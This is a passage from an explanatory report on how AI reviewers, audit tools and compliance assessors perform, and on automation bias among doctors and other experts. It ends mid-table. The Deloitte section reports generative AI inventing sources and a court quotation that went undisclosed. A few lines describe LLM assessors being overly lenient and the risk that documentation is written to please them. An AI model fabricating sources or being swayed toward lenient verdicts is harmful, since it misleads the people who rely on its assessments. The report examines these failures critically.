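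Checking criticisms against the manuscript also catches some kinds of error better than others. It would expose the complaint about the missing pollution correction, but probably not the one about CERN, which the manuscript alone could not refute. So there is fairly strong evidence that current AI reviewers misread papers less often than good human reviewers, but the evidence on whether they make fewer unreasonable demands is weaker.

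### What AI reviewers miss

A reviewer can make only correct criticisms and still miss the one fault that invalidates the paper. To measure how often reviewers miss faults, researchers need papers with known faults. One method is a planted-error test, in which someone adds faults to the material and counts how many an assessor finds.

AAAI's organisers built such a test from 120 papers accepted at the previous year's conference. An LLM edited the papers' source files to introduce 783 faults, one at a time, and the full AAAI-26 system reviewed each altered paper. For comparison, an LLM reviewed the same papers using a single prompt with no separate stages. Another LLM judged whether each review had identified the planted fault. People checked 40 of its verdicts and unanimously agreed with all but one.

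| Type of fault | Faults planted | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system | Valid faults in a sample, according to both human checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

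The separate stages clearly helped, but the full system still had a miss rate of 36%. Some of those misses may have been good judgement, because two people who examined 35 of the planted faults agreed that only 22 were errors a peer reviewer ought to raise. The system missed about a quarter of the faults in the correctness row, which is more trustworthy because both checkers accepted six of the seven faults they examined there.

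The significance stage identified 53% of the significance faults, but the final review mentioned only 45%. The later steps, which were meant to remove unsupported claims and tidy the review, seem to have removed some valid criticisms too.

The test shows that the full system beats a simple prompt, but not whether it beats a human reviewer, because no human reviewers took the test. There is also no false-alarm rate, because Biswas counted only whether a review mentioned the planted fault.

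In the test described earlier, Google's researchers instead used real errors from papers that were later corrected or retracted, and the Paper Assistant Tool found 26 of 29. In one case, a single pass of the same model accepted a false claim about maps between mathematical spaces, but the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

The people who wrote those papers had missed all 29 errors, so this is an impressive result. It may overstate how well the tool would do on a new paper, because somebody had already found every error in the set, and errors that nobody ever notices may be harder to find. The tool also uses Google search when it writes its report, and Jayaram and colleagues mention no safeguard against the tool finding a retraction notice.

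Comparing AI reviews with human reviews is another way to estimate how much the AI reviewers miss. In the 45-scientist study, a single AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, and a second human raised 26%. Reviewers of the same paper mostly notice different things, whether or not one of them is an AI. Together, the three AI reviewers missed 41% of the human criticisms that the scientists had rated correct, significant and well supported. Of the AI criticisms, 26% matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists rated 82% of these correct.

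Newer models have not necessarily closed this gap. Kim, Yoon and colleagues tried later models on an automated version of their test, with an AI in place of the scientists. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39% of the best human points, about the same as Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 raised 27%, fewer than GPT-5.2. The limit of five criticisms was part of the problem. When allowed up to fifteen, GPT-5.4 raised 42%, and the share of its criticisms that passed all three tests did not fall. Anyone who uses an AI reviewer to look for faults should probably let it write a longer list, even though most readers would prefer a shorter one.

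### Whether decisions improve

One purpose of peer review is to decide which papers to publish, and the evidence on AI reviews is thinnest there. At AAAI-26, only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. The review might have contained nothing new to them, or they might have ignored good advice. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the changes were for the better.

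The cardiology study's main measure was agreement with the editor's final decision. The AI's recommendation to publish or reject matched the decision for 27 of 40 manuscripts (68%). The majority view of the human reviewers matched it for 23 of the 32 manuscripts on which they were not tied (72%). Zancanaro and colleagues conclude that AI reviews are "non-inferior", but the sample is too small to support that, since the AI's true agreement rate could be roughly 25 percentage points lower than the humans' or 17 points higher.

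Agreement with an editor is a doubtful standard. Editors normally read the human reviews before they decide, which favors the human reviewers in the comparison. All 40 manuscripts were eventually published, including the 20 that the journal had rejected, so other editors evidently disagreed with those rejections. When the NeurIPS conference sent some of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees, they reached different decisions on 23% of them, and an AI reviewer that agreed perfectly with one committee would have repeated that committee's mistakes.

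Very lenient reviewers are easier to recognise. In the ophthalmology study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each recommended rejecting 2% of the manuscripts, while the human reviewers recommended rejecting 73%. The AI reviews in the cardiology study recommended rejection 41% of the time, so LLMs aren't always this lenient.

The two studies most favourable to AI provide little evidence about publication decisions. All 82 papers in the 45-scientist study had been accepted, so it could not test whether AI can tell papers worth publishing from the rest. Reviewers at rapidPeer were instructed not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal, and the AI reviewer received the same guidelines for one of its two reviews. King and Worthington say they did not measure how much the reviews improved the papers after revision, or the collective effects of switching to AI reviewing. Those effects could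 be serious even if each AI review is better than the human one it replaces. In the 45-scientist study, for instance, pairs of AI reviewers repeated each other's criticisms far more often than pairs of humans did.

A conference could test the effect on decisions directly by giving a random half of its papers AI reviews in addition to human reviews, then later paying specialists to look for serious errors in the accepted papers from both halves. The AI reviews would cost very little by AAAI's figures. Most of the expense would be the specialists' time, which is perhaps why none of these studies ran such a test.

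There is better evidence that AI reviews lead authors to correct their papers. ICML surveyed authors who had used the Paper Assistant Tool. Of those whose papers contained theory, 35% said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted new experiments. At STOC, where authors tend to be more careful with proofs, 12% reported substantial gaps. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", which took seven or eight new pages to fix.

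These are authors' own reports, and the 869 responses at ICML came from a programme that covered about 4,500 papers, so satisfied users may be overrepresented. The published figures also differ. ICML reports that 73% of respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, while Jayaram and colleagues report 91%. Still, authors probably wouldn't rewrite a proof or run a new experiment close to a deadline in response to a worthless comment.

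Jayaram and colleagues warn that when authors use AI to remove obvious faults, weak papers can look stronger than they are and become harder for human reviewers to tell from good ones.

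## AI in audits and in advice to governments

People usually ask for an audit or expert advice on something they can't check themselves, whereas authors know their own paper and can dismiss a bad AI review. Financial auditing is a useful first example because auditors already use AI and a UK regulator inspects their work.

### How financial auditors use AI

A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts contain errors large enough to mislead the people who rely on them. The auditor first works out where serious errors are most likely (risk assessment) and then gathers evidence such as contracts and invoices. A large company may record millions of transactions, so auditors have traditionally tested samples.

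LLMs can help auditors by summarising a year of board minutes and pointing out risks, and other tools match entries in the accounts to supporting documents. Machine-learning tools can also score every ledger entry by how unusual it looks, so that auditors can concentrate on the strangest ones. According to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality*, KPMG has a tool that scans millions of entries this way, and Deloitte uses AI to review board minutes and complex contracts.

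Suppose that 20 of a ledger's 100,000 entries are fraudulent, and the auditor has time to examine 100. A random sample has a 98% chance of including none of the fraudulent entries. If an AI tool flags 1,000 entries, including 15 of the fraudulent ones, and the auditor examines a random 100 of those, the chance of seeing no fraud falls to about 20%. Auditors already choose many of their samples by risk, so the real gain would be smaller, but firms still have good reason to want these tools. However, the other five fraudulent entries are among the 99,000 that the tool did not flag, and the auditor now has a reason not to look there.

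### What audit firms know about the effect on quality

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, asked the six largest audit firms how they decide that an automated tool is fit for use (*Thematic Review*, 2025). The firms were BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. All six tested tools before releasing them. After release, they mainly counted how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes. None formally measured whether the tools made audits better or worse.

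This finding is a little less damning than it sounds, because the review covered all kinds of automated tools, and only some of them used AI. The firms also answered the FRC's questions in 2024, when they used generative AI only for chatbots and similar aids. But a firm that never measured the effect of its older tools has no baseline for judging the new ones.

KPMG's head of audit quality, Emily Jefferis, told Accountancy Age that assessing AI's effect on audit quality is "a subjective matter", and that the firm carefully monitors adoption. Monitoring adoption is a poor substitute for measuring quality, because a tool that misses things does more harm the more people use it. A firm could measure some of the effect on quality objectively by running a tool on old audits in which someone later discovered a serious error, or on a ledger with errors planted in it.

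The FRC, the audit regulator, reported in its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) that some firms had begun to use generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write audit documentation. Its inspectors had seen only limited use of generative AI in the audits they examined, though AI tools for scoring transactions and matching evidence were increasingly common. They judged that 79% of 116 audits needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before. These results don't separate audits that used AI from audits that didn't, so they don't show whether AI made the audits better or worse. The FRC plans to study how the largest firms control and monitor generative AI.

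The inspectors most often found problems with impairment, which means reducing the recorded value of an asset that has lost worth. They found problems in almost half of the inspections that covered it, most commonly in how auditors had challenged management's assumptions. A tool that looks for odd ledger entries won't help much with this, because the doubtful item is usually a forecast.

### The FRC's guidance on generative AI

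The FRC published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) in March. "Agentic" systems carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), no other audit regulator had published guidance of this kind, and the FRC did not write it in response to known failures.

The FRC describes three risks to audit quality. The AI's output may be wrong. The output may be right, but the auditor may misuse it, for example by treating a summary of the leases in a set of contracts as a summary of everything in them. The firm's methods may also rely on the output more heavily than auditing standards allow. Firms can reduce the risk of wrong output through the design of the tool, testing before release, staff training and human review. They can trade these off, so a tool that does well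 in testing may need less review.

The FRC describes two hypothetical cases with very different amounts of human review. In one, an LLM summarises board minutes and points out what matters for the audit, but the auditor must still read the minutes. In the other, an LLM searches a company's contracts for signs that the company may have recorded revenue wrongly. The tool uses these signs to give each contract a risk score, and the auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold. By default, nobody checks the individual scores.

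The contract tool selects which contracts auditors review, so a risky contract with a low score never reaches them. The FRC wants auditors to stay alert for signs of unexpected risk among the contracts the tool did not select, but they will mostly be reading the ones it did. The tool also flags cases for human help when its confidence is low, but this does not catch errors it makes with high confidence. Testing a few low-scoring contracts at random would check more directly for risks the tool missed.

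The FRC argues persuasively that a tool that makes some errors is still worth using if it lowers the overall risk of missing something serious, since an audit provides reasonable assurance rather than certainty. The ledger example shows how a tool can lower that risk, but to know whether it does, a firm has to compare the new procedure with the old one. The FRC concedes that this comparison may be impossible to make with numbers, because AI can cover every item but may provide less conclusive evidence about each one than a traditional test. It therefore leaves the comparison to the professional judgement of firms, which were not measuring the effects of their tools in 2024.

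### Whether LLMs can judge compliance with the EU AI Act

Auditors of AI systems can use AI too. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to assess whether those systems meet rules on matters like data quality and human oversight. An assessment costs €7,500 per system by one estimate, so companies and regulators would like an LLM to do some of the work.

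*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested how well LLMs can assess whether AI systems comply with the EU AI Act. Companies rarely publish the technical documentation that assessors read, so the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write 120 excerpts. They prompted it to invent AI systems for eight uses, including exam proctoring and emergency dispatch, plan how each system would comply with or breach one of five articles of the Act, and then write a matching excerpt. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

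A team of six lawyers, law graduates and law students then scored the excerpts from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), with three people scoring each one. Ten LLMs did the same task, and the researchers compared each LLM's scores with the median human scores. They measured agreement with a statistic called weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

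The disagreement between two scores is the square of the gap between them, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models' kappas ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts.

The human experts agreed with each other less than Gemini agreed with their median, scoring 0.651 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. This doesn't show that Gemini is a better judge than a lawyer, because the median of three people is steadier than any one of them and so is easier to agree with. A fairer test would compare each expert with the median of the others. The experts' disagreement shows how much the "right" answer depends on who gives it. For example, the experts gave one credit-scoring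 excerpt scores of 1, 5 and 5.

For oversight, the direction of an LLM's errors matters as well as their size. o3 mini gave a higher score than the median expert on 54% of the excerpts and a lower score on 2%, so it would tend to pass systems that a lawyer would question. GPT-4o was also too lenient. A prompt to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but reduced its agreement with the experts on every other measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were slightly stricter than the experts, so not all LLMs are too lenient.

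These models are now old, and the limits of the test matter more than the scores. An LLM planned the breaches, and they may be the kind that other LLMs easily notice. Each excerpt concerned a single article. Real assessors also interview staff, read source code and ask the company follow-up questions. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could write their documentation to please an LLM assessor. A document can also describe safeguards that the company never built, which no reader could detect from the document alone. AI agents that test a model directly can avoid that problem.

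Newer models know the law quite well. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a mid-2026 competition, run by the consultancy regenold, in which eight AI systems answered 110 questions about the Act. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with web search answered 89% fully correctly. Of five assistants built specially for such work, only two beat it overall, mainly because they were more concise and cited the law more precisely. The weakest got 63% right. Another LLM marked the answers, and a human reviewer checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them.

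The systems often failed by leaving something out. When asked about a contractor that adapts a licensed AI system and runs it under its own brand, they usually omitted the contractor's duties as a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system. A small company without a lawyer would struggle to notice the omission, because everything in the answer could be true.

Virgolin and colleagues also tested a harder version, a longer conversation in which a simulated user objected that the answer might contain hallucinations. GPT-5.5 with web search fell from 89% to 85%, though one weaker system improved. Companies under assessment have reason to dispute unwelcome findings, so an AI assessor needs to keep its correct findings when a company objects.

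For small companies, the alternatives to an LLM may be worse. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 publicly available compliance checkers. Most were questionnaires, and only two were based on AI. The checkers often left out duties on data governance and cybersecurity, and the researchers warn that relying on them may create a "false sense of compliance". An LLM that answers nine in ten questions correctly might well be an improvement, though neither team compared LLMs with these checkers directly.

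### Where errors enter expert advice

Auditors at least have a standard to check against, but a government adviser often has to decide what the question is about, then search for evidence, select what matters, summarise it, judge what it shows and recommend something. AI can make mistakes at any of these steps.

| Step | Possible AI error | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Invents a source, or fails to find an important one | Anyone who looks up the invented source; only a specialist would miss the absent one |
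| Selection | Leaves out studies that point the other way | A specialist who knows those studies |
| Summary | Misstates what a source found | Anyone who reads the source, especially its author |
| Judgement | Gives weak evidence too much weight | Another expert who examines the same evidence |
| Recommendation | Proposes something that the evidence doesn't support | A reader who follows the argument, or people whom the policy later affects |

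Invented sources get a lot of publicity, partly because it is easy to confirm that they don't exist. But nothing in a report shows that a relevant study was left out. Only someone who knows the field would notice, and governments usually ask for advice because they have too few such people.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. DEWR wanted independent advice on whether the system was working as intended. CFO Dive reports that the contract was originally worth about A$440,000.

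Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August a journalist asked DEWR about errors that a welfare academic had found in it. According to correspondence that DEWR later released, the report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. The report also misnamed a real article and cited it in support of a design principle, although the academic pointed out that the article makes quite a different argument. Five days later the journalist asked DEWR about the report's citations of court cases. Fortune (2025) reported that the errors included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, and that Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, had alerted the media.

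DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to help analyse the system's computer code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. It told Australia's Department of Finance that these uses had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. DEWR complained that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references without mentioning AI as the cause, and demanded the final instalment back. Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000.

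The errors arose in routine tasks that few people would think of as expert judgement. Deloitte missed them in its own checks, DEWR missed them too, and an outsider found them seven weeks after the date on the report. The outsider could do so because DEWR had published the report and because the made-up works were attributed to a real author, who could deny writing them.

Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary, and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. It based that claim on a review directed by its own chief risk officer. The claim may still be true, but if so, the invented sources had done little to support the findings.

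The AI analysis of the code had much more bearing than the footnotes on whether the system worked as intended, but the original report's account of its methods did not mention it. Deloitte disclosed it in the revised version. Nobody has suggested that the analysis was wrong, but a serious mistake in it would have been far harder for readers to find than a false footnote, because they could look up a book in a library catalogue but could not rerun an analysis of code they had never seen.

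### Using AI to sort the public's views

Governments also use AI to analyse responses to public consultations. The UK government's Incubator for AI developed Consult, a tool that proposes themes for each consultation question and matches the responses to them. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Consult on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult ranked the themes almost exactly as expert reviewers did. Its F1 score for matching responses to themes was 0.76 out of 1.

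F1 combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the correct themes that the tool assigns, which equals 1 minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of the assigned themes that are correct.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the two error rates were equal, a score of 0.76 would mean that Consult missed about a quarter of the correct themes and that about a quarter of the themes it assigned were wrong. But Consult could get the same score by missing 39% of the correct themes and assigning no wrong ones, or by missing none and assigning many wrong ones. The two rates must be reported separately to show how often the tool overlooks a theme.

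The rankings can still be right because errors on individual responses partly cancel out when officials total the responses. So Consult seems good at showing how many people raised a common concern, but it might be worse at preserving a rare but important point, such as a nurse's account of a complication that nobody else mentioned.

The comparison with human reviewers may also make the tool look better than it is. The reviewers apparently corrected Consult's choices rather than sorting the responses from scratch, and Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives a median review time of 23 seconds. At that speed, a reviewer may accept a theme merely because it looks plausible, and this counts as agreement with the tool.

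The UK government's Consult tool sorts consultation responses into themes. According to DSIT's *Consult*, a public record from the technology ministry, the tool makes no policy decisions, but officials base their decisions partly on what it shows them. The government intends to use it on major consultations without officials reading every response, although they will still review the themes and the sorting. People whose point was lost in the sorting would probably never find out unless the government showed them which themes their response had been assigned to.

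### Expert panels' own use of AI

The best-known sources of scientific advice on AI are the United Nations panel, the EU panel and the International AI Safety Report, in which about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio review the evidence on AI risks. None appears to have disclosed whether its experts use AI in their work. Many peer reviewers use LLMs, so at least one panel member has probably used one to find or summarise papers.

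That needn't make the advice worse, and an LLM might find studies that the experts would have overlooked. But readers can't tell which steps to check more carefully. A short statement of where the experts used AI would help, as long as it included routine tasks like completing references.

### How soon anyone learns of a mistake

Peer review, audits and advice differ in whether and how quickly anyone can learn that an assessment was wrong. In peer review, authors see their reviews and can dispute a false criticism within days. If the reviewers miss a serious error, other researchers can still find it in the published paper, though this may take years and often nobody tries.

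Managers of an audited company will also object quickly to a false alarm, but have no such reason to object to a clean report. The company's records are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the audit. A missed error may come to light only if the company gets into trouble, an insider speaks up or a regulator happens to inspect that audit. Much the same is true of audits of AI developers, where the evidence may include trade secrets.

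Readers can check the references in published advice within weeks, as they did with Deloitte's. But they may never learn whether the recommendation was sound, because a government follows one course and can't see what would have happened on another.

In both peer review and auditing, then, people usually discover a false alarm sooner than a miss, because a false alarm hurts somebody who knows the facts. In auditing, AI makes slow discovery more harmful. An auditor who doesn't recognise a risky type of contract will make that mistake on a handful of audits a year. A tool with the same weakness could make it on every audit where the firm uses the tool, for years, before anyone discovers the first case. Firms can limit the damage by keeping the tool's score for every contract and transaction. When somebody discovers an error, the firm can then look up how the tool scored that item and search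 its other audits for similar items that the tool didn't flag.

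## What experts do when the AI's judgement is wrong

Organisations that use AI in expert work usually keep a human in the loop, a person who must see or approve the AI's output before it takes effect. This protects against the AI's mistakes only if the person notices them. Some of the earliest experiments on how often people notice used simulated cockpits. Most recent ones come from medicine, where researchers can check a decision against a biopsy or years of follow-up.

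The main problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when available evidence shows it is wrong. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when an editor rejects a sound paper over an AI reviewer's false complaint about a proof. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an auditor passes over a risky contract that a tool scored as safe.

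### The cockpit experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor gauges and a map in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told these 40 students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave wrong instructions for six others.

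In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka found that students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges in front of them showed that the instructions were wrong. Yet they did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for students without the aid. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the other 12. An aid can cause a lot of automation bias and still be worth having if it fails rarely enough.

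The students underrated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Professional pilots showed a similar gap between belief and behaviour, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Nearly all of those who saw a false engine-fire message in a simulator shut the engine down, then said in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Skitka's explanations include the wish to save effort and people's tendency to work less hard when they share a task, even with a computer.

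### Radiologists with wrong suggestions and missing ones

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

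| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists did much better than less experienced ones, but even the very experienced got more than half of the ratings wrong. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, so the drop in the very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

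In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI's suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no real consequences. It isn't clear which way this distorts the result. A system that is rarely wrong does less damage in total, but it also gives people less reason to check it.

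Very experienced readers resisted wrong advice better than inexperienced ones in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal 23% of the time, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated these scans normal 63% of the time both with and without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

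In both experiments the AI had made a visible suggestion. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when the AI flags nothing. Ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The median reader caught 71% of these unaided and 39% with the tool.

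The readers handled the tool's false alarms much better. Among 14 healthy cases that it wrongly flagged, they cleared 39% with AI, up from 21% without it.

Part of this pattern may have nothing to do with the AI. The AI round always came second, and if readers had become more reluctant to call women back by then, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The eye tracking is some evidence against that explanation, because Sánchez notes that readers' gaze changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong. But the change was small. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second on the cancers that the tool missed.

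Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to calling such errors "over-reliance", because the word encourages organisations to respond with training, which doesn't address all the causes. If a tool flags most cancers, the absence of a flag is evidence that an image is normal, and training readers doesn't change that. A reader who gives unflagged images less attention is therefore behaving sensibly most of the time.

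### The 2025 trial of trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested doctors who already knew about the weaknesses of LLMs. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half received the advice unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases.

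Doctors with unchanged advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases had flawed advice, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors used it. The trial included no untrained doctors for comparison, as Sánchez notes, so it doesn't show that the course was useless.

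Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. This objection is serious, because doctors who relied on a textbook with three false entries would presumably do worse too, and nobody would call that automation bias.

To test whether doctors defer to machines in particular or to advice in general, a trial needs a group that receives the same wrong advice under another label, such as a senior colleague's opinion. If doctors follow it just as often, they have no special deference to machines. A group with no advice would also help, because without one the 14-point difference could come partly from good advice raising the comparison group's scores.

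*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether physicians respond differently to advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a human. The researchers gave 265 physicians, 138 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice on each. Human experts prepared all the advice, which was wrong for two of the eight X-rays. Some physicians were told that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice harmed the physicians' diagnoses about equally under either label. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, but they followed it just as much.

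The label did make a difference in a follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where physicians given correct advice were more accurate when they believed it came from an AI. Experiments with labels also test only the effect of what people believe about the source, and LLM advice differs from a colleague's in other ways, such as being fluent and available for every case.

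Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right that much of the harm comes from a general tendency to go along with advice. For an organisation that delegates work to AI, the mistakes get through whether people defer to AI in particular or to advice in general, but the cause affects the choice of remedy. Teaching people about the weaknesses of AI would help if they trusted machines too much, but if they give too much weight to any advice they see, it makes more sense to change when and how they see it.

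Another possible remedy is to select experts who resist bad advice, but the X-ray study gave each radiologist only two cases with wrong advice, which is far too few to identify the resistant ones. In that study, 28% of the radiologists got both of these cases right and 28% got both wrong. If every radiologist had had an even chance of getting each case right, about 25% would have landed in each group.

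### When advice helps on balance

Good advice can outweigh the harm from bad advice. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r1* the expert's accuracy after right advice and *r0* the expert's accuracy after wrong advice. The expert's expected accuracy with the AI is then

*a*·*r1* + (1 − *a*)·*r0*

For the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, *r1* is 0.823 and *r0* is 0.455. Their unaided accuracy is unknown, so the following example is only illustrative and assumes 0.75. Advice then helps if

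*a* > (0.75 − 0.455) ÷ (0.823 − 0.455) ≈ 0.80

In the experiment, 28 of the 40 test suggestions were right, so *a* was 0.70 and the expected accuracy was about 71%, below the 75% assumed without advice. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the expected accuracy would be about 79%. The threshold depends heavily on the assumed unaided accuracy. It falls to about 0.67 if the radiologists would get 70% right on their own, and rises to about 0.94 if they would get 80%.

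The same figures weaken the case for keeping a human in the loop. In this example, the radiologist and AI together are more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI's own accuracy is below about 0.72. They are more accurate than the radiologist alone only if it is above 0.80, so no AI accuracy makes the pair better than both. An organisation might still want a person to take responsibility, but it couldn't justify the pairing on grounds of accuracy.

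The example also assumes that all errors are equally bad and that an unaided radiologist would be equally accurate on the images the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. If the AI fails mainly on images that are hard for everyone, wrong advice does less harm, because the radiologist would often have been wrong anyway. The cockpit experiment doesn't require the assumption about unaided accuracy, because half of the students worked without the aid. Its break-even point also happens to be about 0.80, and the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events.

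Large trials show that AI advice can help in practice. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. AI support also reduced reading work by 44% without increasing false alarms. The tool's benefit therefore outweighed any automation bias it caused.

Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice, which lowers *r1*. Sánchez cites a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

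### Doctors who were hard to mislead, and the trouble with explanations

A *Nature Medicine* study from August 2026 has the most encouraging results on resistance to wrong advice. Nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with the help of an AI tool, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong AI assistance did not mislead the clinicians. The Columbia account makes a slightly weaker claim, that the effect shrinks sharply with clinical training but does not disappear. The doctors were generalists, not dermatologists, so resisting a wrong answer may not require specialist expertise.

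Lay people relied on the AI much more than the physicians did, and explanations increased that reliance. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that a wrong answer alone reduced lay people's accuracy by 14.6%, while a wrong answer with an LLM's explanation reduced it by 21.1%. Lay people also found vague explanations more convincing than specific ones. The physicians improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the answer alone, a difference that could be due to chance. But explanations gave them a better sense of when their own answers were likely to be right.

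*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem among 111 medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced their accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it.

LLMs can write a plausible case for a wrong answer, and someone who lacks the knowledge to judge the answer usually can't judge the case for it either. This limits a safeguard people often propose, which is to have the AI explain its answer so that a person can check the reasoning and reject the answer if the reasoning is bad. The limitation matters for peer review because an AI review consists largely of explanation. A reviewer who knows the paper's subject well may use the review as the physicians did, but one reviewing outside their specialty, as often happens at large conferences, may be closer to the medical students.

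### Judging first, and other remedies

If people give too much weight to advice they have already seen, recording their own judgement first may help. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers in China. They read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each, chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise their answers, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading.

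| | Correct after right advice | Correct after misleading advice |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Advice first | 66.2% | 37.3% |

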